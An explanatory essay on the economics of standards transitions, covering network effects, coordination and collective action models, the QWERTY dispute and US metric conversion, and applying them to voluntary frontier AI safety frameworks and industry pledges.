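# Why voluntary standards transitions stall, and what that means for AI safety standards

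## What a standards transition is, and why AI safety is compared with one

In a standards transition, many independent users or firms move from one established standard or practice to another. Examples include a country switching from pounds to kilograms and an industry whose firms replace one screw thread with another. No single owner controls all the users, so each has to decide to switch, or someone has to require it.

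The word "standard" has several meanings. In the formal sense set out in ISO's *Consumers and Standards*, a standard is a document that gives rules or guidelines for common and repeated use, and that a recognised body has approved after experts reached a consensus. (ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, is a network of national standards bodies.) Other standards become established through widespread use, without formal approval. Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, give the example of CUDA, the chipmaker Nvidia's computing platform, which became the industry's standard for training AI models because so many developers used it. A standard can also prescribe how a firm manages itself, for instance how it assesses risks and responds to incidents, and much of the work on AI standards so far has been on standards of this kind.

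A transition is harder than a first adoption because users and equipment are already tied to the old standard, and switching this installed base costs money. *U.S. Metrication FAQs*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes two approaches. A government can require everyone to switch, in which case organisations pay up front, the benefits come soon and one system remains. It can also leave the decision to the market, in which case each firm absorbs the cost into its ordinary business, but the change takes longer and people who work with two systems at once make mistakes.

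### Compatibility standards and safety standards

ISO's everyday examples of what standards do include a bank card that works almost anywhere in the world and a baby's toy without sharp edges. The card depends on a compatibility standard, which becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. A card that only one bank's machines could read would be of little use, and each additional machine that accepts it makes it more useful to every cardholder. Economists call this a network effect. Standards for the threads on nuts and bolts also have network effects, as do the protocols that devices use to exchange data on the internet.

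A safety standard limits harm, and much of its benefit goes to people other than the adopter. If a standard requires toys to have rounded edges, for example, the manufacturer pays for the rounding and the child benefits. A rounded toy doesn't become safer when other manufacturers round theirs, so a manufacturer's incentive to adopt the standard doesn't grow as the standard spreads, unless parents can see the difference and will pay for it.

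Mueller and Yoo, two legal scholars who favour voluntary standards for AI, concede that firms have strong reasons to adopt standards that let products work together, but that other standards impose costs and offer no immediate return. Their example is a standard against algorithmic bias, which may not increase a company's profits in the short term.

### From recommendation to legal duty

Most standards are voluntary, meaning that no law requires anyone to adopt them. But the pressure to adopt a voluntary standard varies considerably.

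The weakest form is a recommendation, such as an ISO standard. A firm that ignores it breaks no promise and loses at most the benefits of adopting it.

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with the White House. Duball's report on the agreement is headlined *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. A company that breaks a public pledge like this risks its reputation and possibly government action. The US Federal Trade Commission polices deceptive business practices, and Mueller and Yoo suggest that government could hold firms to what they have told the public about the standards they follow.

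An industry membership rule makes the promise a condition of membership. The economists Farrell and Simcoe (2011) point out in *Four Paths to Compatibility* that some standard-setting organisations require their members to license, royalty-free, any patents that a standard draws on. The weakness of such a rule is that it binds only members.

Suppliers meet a buyer's requirement because they want the sale. A customer as large as Walmart can move a whole market this way. It did much to standardise radio-frequency identification chips, the small tags that let a reader identify goods at a distance, by committing to one specification. A condition set by a gatekeeper, a firm or body that controls access others need, is stronger because it is harder to avoid. A supplier who dislikes a buyer's terms can look for another buyer, but when AT&T set the rules for connecting anything to the American telephone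 network, as it long did, equipment makers had few other networks to turn to. Apple similarly keeps tight control over applications for the iPhone.

The legal duty, or mandate, comes last, usually with a date and a penalty. For example, toy safety standards are compulsory in Albania and Malaysia, according to ISO. Because the same standard can be advisory in one country and legally required in another, readers cannot tell from its wording alone how voluntary it is.

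Only this last degree is legally mandatory, but a small firm that stands to lose its largest customer may not notice much difference. The threat of regulation can also strengthen the weaker degrees. Mueller and Yoo count it among the most powerful checks on voluntary standards that are weak or only partly followed, because firms may adopt a standard to avoid regulation. Where that happens, the "voluntary" standard succeeds partly because firms expect a law if they don't adopt it.

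### Four routes to compatibility

Users who would all like their products to work together still have to settle on a standard, or find a way to do without a common one. Farrell and Simcoe describe four routes:

- In a standards war, the sponsors of rival technologies compete in the market, each hoping that early buyers will draw in the rest.
- In a negotiation, firms meet in a standard-setting organisation and seek a broad consensus before it endorses a design.
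- A dictator, which may be the owner of a dominant platform, a very large customer or a government agency, imposes a standard on everyone else.
- With converters, users keep their different systems and connect them through adapters or translators.

Industries often start on one route and finish on another. Farrell and Simcoe acknowledge that the trade-offs among the four routes are much better understood in theory than measured in practice.

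They drew up the list for compatibility, and not all of it applies to safety. Toy manufacturers can negotiate a safety standard, and a government can impose one. But an adapter that joins two kinds of plug has no obvious counterpart here, since no such device protects a child from a toy whose manufacturer ignored the standard. Competition between standards may also work differently. Critics of private standard-setting fear that firms will choose whichever organisation lets them write the weakest rules. Mueller and Yoo think public backlash would deter most firms, which is plausible for toys but harder to judge for a technical document that few outsiders can assess.

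### Frontier developers and their safety frameworks

A frontier developer is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, that trains some of the most capable AI models of their time. California's SB 53, a state law, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), including later fine-tuning, and classes a developer as "large" if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*.

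A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its most capable models. These risks are typically catastrophic. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) lists chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over the AI system. Anthropic calls its policy the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its own the Preparedness Framework.

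Most of them work in roughly the same way. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve of them, and was published by METR, a research organisation that introduced the idea in 2023. The developer first names a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk without new safeguards. In the version that METR compared, one of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to give people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The developer then tests its models for signs that they are approaching the threshold. If one is, the developer commits to make misuse harder for people who have access to the model and to guard its weights more closely. The weights are the learned numbers that make up the model, and a thief who copied them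 could run it. Most of the twelve companies also commit to hold back a model whose safeguards are not ready, and most commit to halt its development.

This is a standard only in a loose sense. Each company wrote its own framework and can revise it, no recognised body approved the result, and METR found substantial differences between the frameworks. Developers might move towards a shared practice of setting thresholds in advance, testing against them, and holding back when safeguards lag. They would no longer release models without a published rule of that kind.

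Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, argue that loose talk of standards in AI evaluation does harm. AI evaluations are tests of what a model can do and how it behaves, and the frameworks also rely on them. In other fields, an evaluation checks a product against a standard already agreed on. In AI, they argue, the tests came first and are used in place of that agreement, so a company can pick the tests that suit it and still have some of the authority of a standards body. This is a good reason to use the word carefully, but the history of standards is still relevant, because the question of how competing firms come to adopt a costly practice arises whatever the practice is called.

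The comparison is well established. *Repurposing the Wheel* (Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues, 2023) describes a series of workshops that looked for lessons in banking, workplace safety, cybersecurity, green building and medical devices. In 2025 the US Department of Commerce turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. When the White House and six companies announced their commitment in September 2026, a commentator at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, described it as a path toward a "self-regulation standard" (Londono, 2026, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*).

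### The inference from metrication, and two doubts about it

Frontier safety frameworks are still mostly voluntary. Many companies have published one, but only a few jurisdictions have begun to turn risk management into formal requirements, according to CADE's summary of the second International AI Safety Report, *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*. California now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, but developers set the thresholds themselves. Competition between developers has also affected their safety promises. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a graded review of nine companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally, some of them citing conditions that depend on what rivals do.

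National Geographic's *Here's the real reason the U.S. doesn't use the metric system* attributes the country's slow adoption, which is becoming "a multi-century endeavor", to its voluntary approach. The same argument applied to AI is that voluntary standards stall even when most people concerned think they are better, and that AI safety standards, being voluntary, will therefore stall until a law compels adoption. Sceptics of self-regulation reach much the same conclusion without relying on history. They expect firms to sign principles and change little, which critics call "ethics washing".

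It is doubtful that voluntary transitions generally stall. Failures stay visible for decades, but people stop noticing a successful standard once it is built into their equipment. Farrell and Simcoe cite an estimate that a typical laptop implements between 250 and 500 compatibility standards, and the organisations that set such standards typically have no power to enforce them. We can't tell from a few famous failures how often voluntary adoption fails. Mueller and Yoo base their optimism on this same record, specifically the internet, mobile networks and encryption. However, many of those successes are compatibility standards, where each adopter gains from using the same standard as the others.

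That raises the other doubt, whether AI safety is the same kind of problem. A developer that delays a release to finish its safeguards bears the cost of the delay, while much of the benefit goes to the public and a rival that does not wait may take its customers. If this is right, remedies that work for incompatible equipment, such as an agreed date for everyone to switch, may do little for firms that gain by staying out. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) describes how leading developers have grown more vocal about the need for regulation. One would expect such calls from firms that would accept a cost if their rivals had to bear it too, but a wish to shape the rules would explain them just as well.

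The difference could also work in favour of AI safety. AI companies can face lawsuits for negligence or defective products, and Mueller and Yoo note that a court may take adherence to an accepted standard as evidence of reasonable care. A firm that still uses inches has no comparable reason to switch to metric. AI safety standards also differ from one another. A common format for reporting flaws in models would become more useful as more developers adopted it, much as a network protocol does. A promise to stop training a model until its safeguards are ready does not attract adopters in this way, and it most disadvantages a developer that keeps it alone.

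## The theory: why adopters wait for one another

Economists worked out most of the theory of standards transitions in the 1980s, with telephones, computers and typewriters in mind. They wanted to know whether an industry could stay on an old standard even though everyone in it would be better off on a new one.

Adopters wait for one another because of network effects. Farrell and Klemperer (2006), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, distinguish direct from indirect network effects. A direct effect arises when users deal with one another, as speakers of a language do. An indirect effect runs through suppliers. A games console with many owners, for example, attracts more game studios, and every owner benefits from the extra games. In both cases, each user has a reason to guess what the rest will do before choosing. People join the network they expect to win, which makes the expectation self-fulfilling.

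### When firms know what the others want

Farrell and Saloner (1985), in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, asked whether the benefits of a common standard can trap an industry in an inferior one. They found that this cannot happen if the firms have identical preferences and complete information, meaning that each firm knows exactly what the others stand to gain.

Suppose three firms all want the whole industry to switch, and they decide one after another, each seeing what the earlier ones did. If the first two have switched, the third switches too, because otherwise it would be alone on the old standard. The second firm can predict this, so if the first has switched, it also switches, knowing the third will follow. The first firm can predict both responses, so it switches, and all three adopt the new standard without a law or a promise.

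The same reasoning applies to any number of firms, but the first firm has to trust every later firm to reason the same way. Farrell and Klemperer accept the result only "if one trusts long chains of backward induction". Three large manufacturers might well reason this way about each other, but ten thousand machine shops probably would not.

### When firms have to guess

The result also changes if each firm knows how much it would gain from switching but not how much the others would. In Farrell and Saloner's model, some firms then switch first, some wait and follow if another firm starts, and some never switch.

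An example with invented numbers shows how this happens. Two firms can each switch to a new standard on either of two dates. Each firm gains v if both switch. It knows its own v, but knows only that the other firm's v is equally likely to be anywhere between −5 and 5. A firm with a negative v would rather keep the old standard. A firm that switches alone gets v − 4, because it has nobody to be compatible with. A firm that stays behind alone loses 2. If neither switches, both get 0.

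Working through the expected payoffs gives this pattern:

- A firm with v above about 1.8 switches on the first date.
- A firm with v between −2 and 1.8 waits, and follows on the second date if the other has switched.
- A firm with v below −2 never switches.

Some firms follow reluctantly. A firm with a v of −1 would have preferred that nobody move, but once the other firm has moved, it follows because that leaves it worse off by 1, rather than by 2 if it stays behind.

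Now suppose that both firms have a v of 1, so each would gain 1 if they switched together. But each sees a 30% chance that the other is the kind that never follows, in which case going first would leave it 4 worse off than if both switched. Going first is therefore worth 1 − 1.2, or −0.2, on average, while a firm that waits loses nothing and can still follow. The result is excess inertia, in which both firms wait and neither learns that the other would have followed. Even a firm with a v of 1.5, which would gain slightly on average by going first, does better to wait and see if the other firm will go first.

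An obvious remedy is for the firms to talk. Farrell and Saloner studied non-binding communication, in which each firm says beforehand whether it favours the change. This is enough for the two firms with a v of 1. Both say yes, so each learns that the other wants to switch, and they switch together.

However, talking can make things worse when the firms disagree. Suppose one firm has a v of 2 and the other a v of −1, so their joint gain from switching would be 1. If they say nothing, the keen firm goes first and the reluctant one follows. If they talk first, the reluctant firm says it is opposed, since it would rather neither firm switched. The keen firm now knows its partner's v is below zero, so it raises its estimate of the chance that the partner will never follow from 30% to 60%. Going first is now worth 2 − 2.4 = −0.4 to the keen firm, so it does not switch and the joint gain is lost.

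A standards committee that works by consensus can start an industry's move to a new standard when its members already agree. When they disagree, the committee gives opponents a place to state their objections, which deters firms that might otherwise have switched.

### The installed base

In practice, users usually arrive over many years, and the earlier ones have already paid for the old equipment. Farrell and Saloner (1986) built a second model around this fact in *Installed Base and Compatibility*. They concluded that when a transition has to be gradual, the first users to adopt the new standard bear more than their share of the cost of incompatibility.

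Suppose an old standard has 100 users who can't leave it, and 10 new users arrive each year. Each year, the old standard gives each user a benefit of 1 for every user on it, and the new standard gives 2. If every newcomer picks the new standard, those who arrive in the first year each get a benefit of 20 that year, when the old standard would have given them about 100. The new standard catches up in the fifth year, when it has 50 users. Someone who joined in the first year needs nine years to make up the early losses, but someone who joins in the fifth year is never behind.

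If the equipment lasts only five years, first-year buyers will choose the old standard, and second-year buyers will face the same choice when the old standard's installed base is slightly larger. The new standard may never be adopted, even if it would have benefited later users greatly.

An industry can also switch to a new standard even though its users as a whole lose by it, which Farrell and Saloner call excess momentum. Newcomers who choose the new standard strand existing users on a network that has stopped growing, and they have no reason to take that loss into account. A slow transition therefore isn't necessarily too slow, since some of the delay may protect people who would otherwise be left with equipment that nobody supports.

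Sellers can exploit both effects. A company that owns the old standard may need to cut its prices only until its installed base is too large for a newcomer to challenge. A company with a new product can announce it early, so that some buyers wait instead of adopting the old standard. Farrell and Saloner found that such tactics may leave users better or worse off.

### Ten firms and a compatibility standard

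A simpler example (example A) shows the tipping point. Ten firms use an old standard, which is worth 1 to each firm for every other firm using it. A new standard is worth 2 to each firm for every other firm using it, but switching costs 3. All ten firms must decide at the same time whether to switch.

If all the firms stay, each gets 9. If they all switch, each gets 18 minus the switching cost of 3, which is 15. But a firm that switches alone has nobody to connect with and gets −3.

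A firm's best choice depends on how many others switch. If k others do, staying is worth 9 − k and switching is worth 2k − 3. The two are equal when k is 4, so a firm does better by switching if more than four others switch and by staying if fewer do. Both "everyone stays" and "everyone switches" are stable, because a firm that deviates alone ends up worse off.

This is a coordination problem because each firm would switch if it were sure that the others would. The earlier chain of reasoning for the three firms doesn't work here, because all the firms move at the same time and none can go first and let the others see. A shared date can be enough to get them to switch. If every firm believes that the rest will change over on 1 June, switching that day is worth 15 and staying is worth 0, so the date needs no penalty behind it. If every firm instead expected the others to stay, a regulator relying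 on fines alone would have to set the fine above 12 to get the first firm to switch.

A committed group can also start the change. If five firms switch together, each of the other five gains by following. Until the others follow, the first five get only 5 each, down from 9, so they need to be confident or patient.

A converter reduces the loss from switching first. Suppose an adapter lets firms on different standards deal with each other at the old value of 1. A lone switcher now gets 6, only 3 less than it had before. But a lone holdout also benefits, getting 9 instead of nothing. The tipping point falls only slightly, from more than four other firms having switched to more than three. Converters may therefore start transitions that take a very long time to finish.

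### Ten firms and a safety standard

In example B, adopting a standard costs a firm 3 and gives each of the ten firms, including the adopter, a benefit of 1. The benefit might be a lower risk of an accident that would discredit the whole industry.

If all ten adopt, each receives 10 and pays 3, which leaves 7. If none adopts, each gets 0. As in example A, everyone is better off if all adopt. But each adopter pays 3 and gets back only 1 from its own adoption, so adopting loses it 2 however many others adopt.

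| Other firms that have adopted | Example A: stay | Example A: switch | Example B: don't adopt | Example B: adopt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | −3 | 0 | −2 |
| 2 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| 9 | 0 | 15 | 9 | 7 |

Example B has no tipping point. Each firm does better by not adopting, whatever the others do, even though all would gain if all adopted. Economists call this a collective action problem. Neither a shared adoption date nor better information about the other firms helps, because even a firm that is certain the other nine will adopt on 1 June gets 9 by staying out and 7 by joining them.

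A penalty only has to exceed 2 to make adoption the better choice for every firm, even though the total gain at stake is 70. A fine would work, and so would losing a customer or an insurer, provided the loss is worth more than 2.

The firms can also change the game by making their promises conditional. Suppose each can sign an agreement to adopt only if all nine others do, and a reliable party verifies who has adopted. A firm that signs risks nothing, because if any other firm refuses, nobody has to adopt and everyone still gets 0. If all sign, everyone gets 7. A firm that refuses can no longer benefit from the others' efforts, because its refusal releases them from the agreement. So signing is never worse than refusing, and it is better by 7 if the other nine sign.

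The agreement depends heavily on verification. Once it is running, a firm that secretly drops the standard gets 9 instead of 7, so the others must be able to notice and respond. Requiring unanimity also makes the agreement fragile, because a single firm with adoption costs of 12 would refuse to sign and thereby release the other nine. If the firms lower the requirement to nine signatures, each would like to be the one that stays out. Farrell and Klemperer describe contingent contracts, in the related setting of network adoption, as theoretically promising but little used. AI developers whose promises to pause depend on what their rivals do are attempting something similar, and they have the same difficulty verifying compliance.

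A smaller group can still benefit. If four firms bind one another to adopt, each gets 1, even if the other six contribute nothing. But those six get 4 each, so every member of the group would rather be outside it.

### Large groups, pairs and committed minorities

A coordination problem looks easy in theory because everyone wants the same outcome. In *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990) tested how people handle one when real money is at stake.

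Groups of 14 to 16 students at Texas A&M University each chose a number from 1 to 7, called effort, without talking to one another. A student's pay rose by 20 cents for each point in the group's lowest number and fell by 10 cents for each point in the student's own number. Each student earned $1.30 in a round if everyone chose 7 and 70 cents if everyone chose 1, but a student who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 earned only 10 cents. After each round the experimenters announced the lowest number, and the group played again.

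The students' first choices varied widely, but Crawford (1991), in *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*, reports that 72% of them had reached the lowest effort within ten rounds. The experimenters then removed the cost of effort, so that choosing 7 could never earn less than choosing a lower number. This time 84% chose 7 immediately, and 96% had reached it by the fifth round, which suggests that the students understood the game. When the experimenters brought the cost back, 84% dropped to the lowest effort within five rounds, although almost all of the group had just been choosing 7 for several rounds.

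Pairs behaved differently. Under the original payments, 90% of students who kept the same partner reached the highest effort within seven rounds. When partners changed every round, choices showed no clear trend.

Crawford attributes the failure of the large groups to strategic uncertainty, or doubt about what the other players will do. If a player thinks each of 14 others is 95% likely to choose 7, the chance that all of them will is slightly less than 50%. With one partner, the chance is 95%. A player with a fixed partner also has a reason to choose a high number now, because it may encourage the partner to do so later.

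The large-group result rests on only seven independent observations, by the count of Fatas, Neugebauer and Perote (2004), because students within a group influenced one another. The payment rule was also unusually harsh. One cautious person could spoil the outcome for fifteen others, whereas in example A the change can survive several holdouts. When the same experimenters later tied pay to the group's median choice, groups of nine almost always settled at their first median. This is closer to what people usually mean by lock-in, where an accident at the start decides where the group ends up.

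In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) tested whether a determined minority can change a convention that a group has already settled on. They recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round the software paired people at random within their group, showed both the same picture of a face and asked them to name it. Each earned 10 cents if the names matched and lost 10 cents if they didn't. Players saw only their own partner's answer, but every group soon agreed on a name.

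The researchers then had confederates in each group start using a different name and keep using it whatever happened. In five groups, confederates made up less than 25% of the players. All five attempts failed, and on average only 6% of the ordinary players were using the new name at the end. In the other five groups, confederates made up between 25% and 31%, and most of the ordinary players in each group switched to the new name. In one comparison, a single additional confederate made the difference between failure and success.

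Centola and colleagues warn that 25% is not a universal figure. The *Supplementary Materials for Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) describe simulations in which the required minority falls below 10% if people value the new convention twice as highly as the old one. Switching costs raise the required minority, but the players in the experiment had no equipment to replace, and the new name was as good as the old one. In example A, where the switching cost is 3, half the firms must switch before the rest will follow, even though the new standard is twice as valuable.

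The confederates also kept using their name regardless of the money, and few firms can ignore money for long. In a collective action problem, their persistence wouldn't have worked. Nine committed adopters in example B give the tenth firm a benefit of 9 whether or not it joins them, so it has no reason to join.

### Rivals that avoid a common standard

Competitors may not see a shared standard as a benefit, although the discussion so far has assumed that each firm gains from every other firm that shares its standard. In early 1997 two groups of firms introduced 56K modems, which connected to the internet by telephone much faster than earlier modems. The two versions performed identically but were incompatible, so a modem fell back to 33K if the customer's internet service provider used the other version.

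Both versions of the 56K modem sold badly, although most theories of the time would have predicted that the market would quickly tip to one of them. According to *Adoption Delay in a Standards War* (Rysman, 2003), the two sides blamed the standards war for the poor sales and turned to the International Telecommunication Union, which issued a common standard, V.90, in early 1998. Sales immediately rose dramatically.

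Augereau, Greenstein and Rysman (2006), in *Coordination versus differentiation in a standards war*, found that internet service providers were less likely to adopt a version that more of their competitors had adopted. A possible explanation, from Rysman's model, is that a provider that picks the leading version may serve a larger market but will face more rivals selling the same thing. Picking the other version means less price competition until a version wins. Consumers who see providers split between the two can't tell which will win, so they wait. Meanwhile, the larger market that would have rewarded a common choice doesn't exist yet, so providers have even less reason to agree.

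In the model, this deadlock can occur when competition is strong enough, even if the network effects are large, but it disappears if only one standard is available. The V.90 case fits this. The International Telecommunication Union's intervention was mild, because it issued a recommendation that no law obliged modem makers or providers to follow. They had asked for a decision, and they followed it once it was made.

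### The dispute over the QWERTY keyboard

Economists disagree about whether markets get stuck on inferior standards, and much of their debate has been about the typewriter. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, argued that the familiar keyboard layout had survived because typists and employers depended on each other. As touch typing spread, employers bought the machines that trained typists could use, and learners studied the layout that employers had. Changing the keys on a machine was cheaper than retraining a typist, so manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists. By the time August Dvorak patented a rival layout in the 1930s, few people had a reason to learn it. In David's view, competition had pushed the industry to standardize too early on the wrong layout.

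Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) that the evidence for Dvorak's superiority was poor. A US Navy study from the 1940s had reported large gains, but its comparisons were badly controlled, and Dvorak himself, then serving in the Navy, may have been involved in it. A government study in 1956 found no advantage that would justify retraining typists. Liebowitz and Margolis also pointed out that QWERTY had faced real competition from other layouts in its early years.

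The critics' objection went beyond typewriters. Lewin (2001), in *The Market Process and the Economics of QWERTY*, calls David's article a paradigm case for the study of path dependence, the idea that early events shape later outcomes. Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996), which restates the critics' case for general readers, accepts that the past influences the future but rejects the stronger claim that markets become "locked in" to choices that no longer make sense.

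Some laboratory evidence supports the critics. Jane Takes on History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) describes a 2009 study in which Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan looked for markets that would stay with an inferior product and found none. They concluded that the danger existed mainly "in the minds of theorists". This is hard to reconcile with the students who slid to the lowest effort unless the details of the game matter a great deal, as the contrast between pairs and large groups suggests they do.

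This criticism weakens David's example more than his mechanism. Typists and employers could each have chosen sensibly and still kept the layout in place, whether or not a better one existed. Two decades later, Farrell and Klemperer still held that long-term choices in network markets depend mainly on early preferences and early information.

Liebowitz and Margolis's lasting point is that the survival of an old standard doesn't show that anyone would gain by leaving it. If switching cost each firm 10 instead of 3 in example A, a complete transition would leave each firm with 8, less than the 9 it has now. An outside observer would see ten firms on the old standard in both cases, but they would be suffering from excess inertia only at the lower cost. Farrell and Klemperer therefore separate the question of whether QWERTY passed a good market test when the market tipped to it from the question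 of whether a switch today would be worth the cost. The answer to both could be no, in which case the early choice was a mistake that is no longer worth correcting.

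## The United States and the metric system

Americans have been free to use the metric system since 1866, but no law has ever required the country as a whole to switch to it. Most people still use customary units, such as inches, pounds and gallons, in daily life, while much of industry uses metric. The United States is the usual example of a voluntary standards transition that stalled, although for most of the period since 1866 Congress didn't ask anyone to switch. When the federal government tied highway money to metric drawings in the 1990s, most state highway departments began to comply.

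The House committee that proposed the 1866 law expected people to get used to metric units, after which Congress could set a date for using nothing else. Congress never set one. The 1866 law did nothing to promote the new units either, according to GAO's *Getting A Better Understanding Of The Metric System* (1978). (GAO, then the General Accounting Office, audits the federal government for Congress.)

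In 1875 the United States was one of 17 countries to sign the Treaty of the Meter, which created an international bureau to maintain the standard meter and kilogram. In 1893 the federal superintendent of weights and measures defined the yard and the pound in terms of those two units. The American yard has had a metric definition ever since, but workshops continued to build in inches.

### The engineers who defended the inch

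The historian Stephen Mihm argues in *Inching toward Modernity* (2022) that the attacks on the metric system in the United States began with some of the country's most forward-looking engineers and manufacturers. They led the machine-tool, railroad and metalworking industries and had set the nation's first industrial standards, which they based on the inch. Many of them also shaped scientific management, the attempt to run factories by careful measurement and planning. Popular and scholarly accounts usually blame the metric system's failure in the United States on backward-looking conservatives instead.

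Coleman Sellers, a Philadelphia engineer, asked in an 1874 article whether the metric system would be worth the cost of introducing it into workshops. William Sellers, from the same family and firm, had devised the inch-based screw thread that became the American standard. In 1904 the engineer Frederick Halsey published a book called *The Metric Fallacy*. Opponents of the metric system took their case to congressional hearings, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers and the National Association of Manufacturers, and the bills to adopt it failed.

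Mihm gives a smaller example of the same pattern. In 1889 the New England Railroad Club, which represented some of the region's smaller companies, proposed considering the metric system. The club had a history of opposing the standard component sizes that its competitors elsewhere preferred. Companies that disliked the existing inch standards had less to lose if everyone abandoned them.

Mihm's engineers had built the installed base themselves and had worked out what replacing it would cost. If they were right about the cost, their resistance was not excess inertia, because the industry as a whole would not have gained by switching. This explanation fits the 1970s less well, because by then most large manufacturers supported conversion, and the strongest opposition came from the public, organised labour and many small businesses.

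### The ten-year plan and the 1975 Act

Britain began converting to metric in 1965, and in 1968 Congress asked the Department of Commerce to study whether the United States should follow. The National Bureau of Standards, now NIST, conducted the study. The study group soon concluded that the country was already gradually moving to metric, so it focused on how to convert instead of whether to do so.

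*A Metric America*, a report published in July 1971, recommended that Congress commit firmly to conversion, allow ten years for the country to become predominantly metric, and set up a central body to coordinate the change. Each industry would draw up its own timetable within the ten years. Schools would start teaching metric early, and each party would bear its own conversion costs. This was a sensible plan for a coordination problem, provided that firms believed the country would keep to the deadline.

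Critics, including former members of the study group, accused the bureau of favouring conversion from the start and neglecting the costs. The bureau had estimated that if the country had gone metric by 1970, its exports in 1975 would have been $600 million higher. GAO's review of the study found that imports would also have risen, by about $100 million, and a Commerce official said the $600 million estimate was not very reliable. Union representatives expected conversion to lead to job losses. They argued that American firms would have to raise their prices to cover the cost of converting, while foreign firms already making metric goods would gain a larger market.

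In 1972 the Senate passed a bill to make the country predominantly metric within ten years, but the House took no action. Further bills failed until 1975, when their supporters dropped the ten-year provision. Congress then passed the Metric Conversion Act, and President Gerald Ford signed it on 23 December.

The new law committed the government to "coordinate and plan the increasing use of the metric system" and created the US Metric Board to coordinate voluntary conversion. Congress set no deadline, required no one to convert and therefore provided no penalty. It offered no money to firms that converted and left open who should pay. In his signing statement, kept in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *HR8674 Metric Conversion Act of 1975* (1975), Ford stressed that conversion would be "completely voluntary". He also said that the bill implemented the bureau's proposal for a coordinated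 national programme. However, the bill lacked the time limit and firm commitment the bureau had wanted.

### When metric became the "preferred" system

Congress added the phrase "preferred system of weights and measures" to the 1975 Act in August 1988, as part of a large trade law. Many accounts, including National Geographic's, wrongly say that the Act made metric the preferred system from the start. Its original wording, reproduced in the amendment note to the U.S. Code's *Declaration of policy*, contains no preference. In 1978 GAO described national policy as preferring neither system and leaving the outcome to the voluntary choices of those affected.

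The mistake is easy to make because the official compilation, U.S. Congress' *Metric Conversion Act of 1975* (1975), prints the amended text under the old title. That text also lists reasons for converting, such as the disadvantage that American firms face in metric markets. Most of these reasons also date from 1988, when Congress added five of the seven findings at the head of the Act (U.S. Code, 2013).

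In 1975, Congress put off deciding whether to choose the metric system, so businesses that waited to see what others would do had no official goal to wait for. This affects what we can learn from the case about voluntary standards, because the years that followed do not show a country ignoring its own decision.

### The Metric Board

The Metric Board had 17 members and, in the words of the Act, "no compulsory powers". It could hold hearings, publish research, inform the public and help an industry that had already decided to convert, but it could not campaign for conversion. GAO's *Oversight of the United States Metric Board* (1979) told Congress that the Board was supposed neither to advocate nor to discourage conversion, but that this did not require it to be passive.

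Congress reserved seats on the Metric Board for manufacturers, retailers, unions, small businesses, builders, teachers, consumers and others, which gave every affected group a voice, including those opposed to metric. The Senate did not confirm the members until 1978, more than two years after Ford signed the Act, and in 1979 they were still arguing about whether their job included encouraging metric use. They settled on a resolution that used the word "voluntary" seven times and said the Board "must remain objective". The U.S. Metric Association's *The United States Metric Board (USMB)*, which reprints the resolution, blames the weak law and President Jimmy Carter's appointment of known opponents. The association campaigns for metric, so its judgement of the members is hardly neutral, but the resolution supports its account of the confusion.

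The chemical industry brought the Board a plan to ship and bill industrial chemicals mainly in metric units by 1984. In a survey of chemical companies, 72% had agreed with it. The Board held hearings and endorsed the plan, but said this was "not a mandate to proceed" and that each company would decide for itself. The Board could publicise the date but do little to convince each company that the others would keep to it.

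In 1981 the Board told Congress that it lacked the clear mandate needed for national conversion. President Ronald Reagan closed it the following year to save money. His administration stated in its budget that the Board had accomplished its mission of familiarising the public with the metric system. Frank Mankiewicz, then head of National Public Radio, later described lobbying a Reagan aide to get rid of the Board.

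The Board's final report favoured conversion more than its resolutions had. It found that conversion had not been excessively expensive, that it faced no substantial legal or technical barriers, and that using two systems confused every part of American society. It recommended that the government reconsider national policy.

### What GAO found in 1978

GAO had surveyed far more people than the Board's members could hear from. It sent questionnaires to the 500 largest industrial corporations, 1,400 small businesses, 400 construction associations, and every state government and state education agency. More than 70% of each group replied. GAO also commissioned a public opinion poll and studied individual industries.

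Some 76% of the large corporations supported conversion, though most supported it only "somewhat". While 66% thought the advantages would outweigh the disadvantages for the country, only 37% thought so for their own business. The small businesses that replied were divided, and the opponents felt more strongly. Most of the public was opposed.

The gap between 37% and 66% could mean that much of the benefit of a firm's conversion goes to its customers and suppliers, as network effects would suggest. Or companies may have repeated the claim that metric was good for the country because they had heard it so often. GAO leaned towards scepticism, asking who would receive the benefits if nearly everyone expected them to go to someone else.

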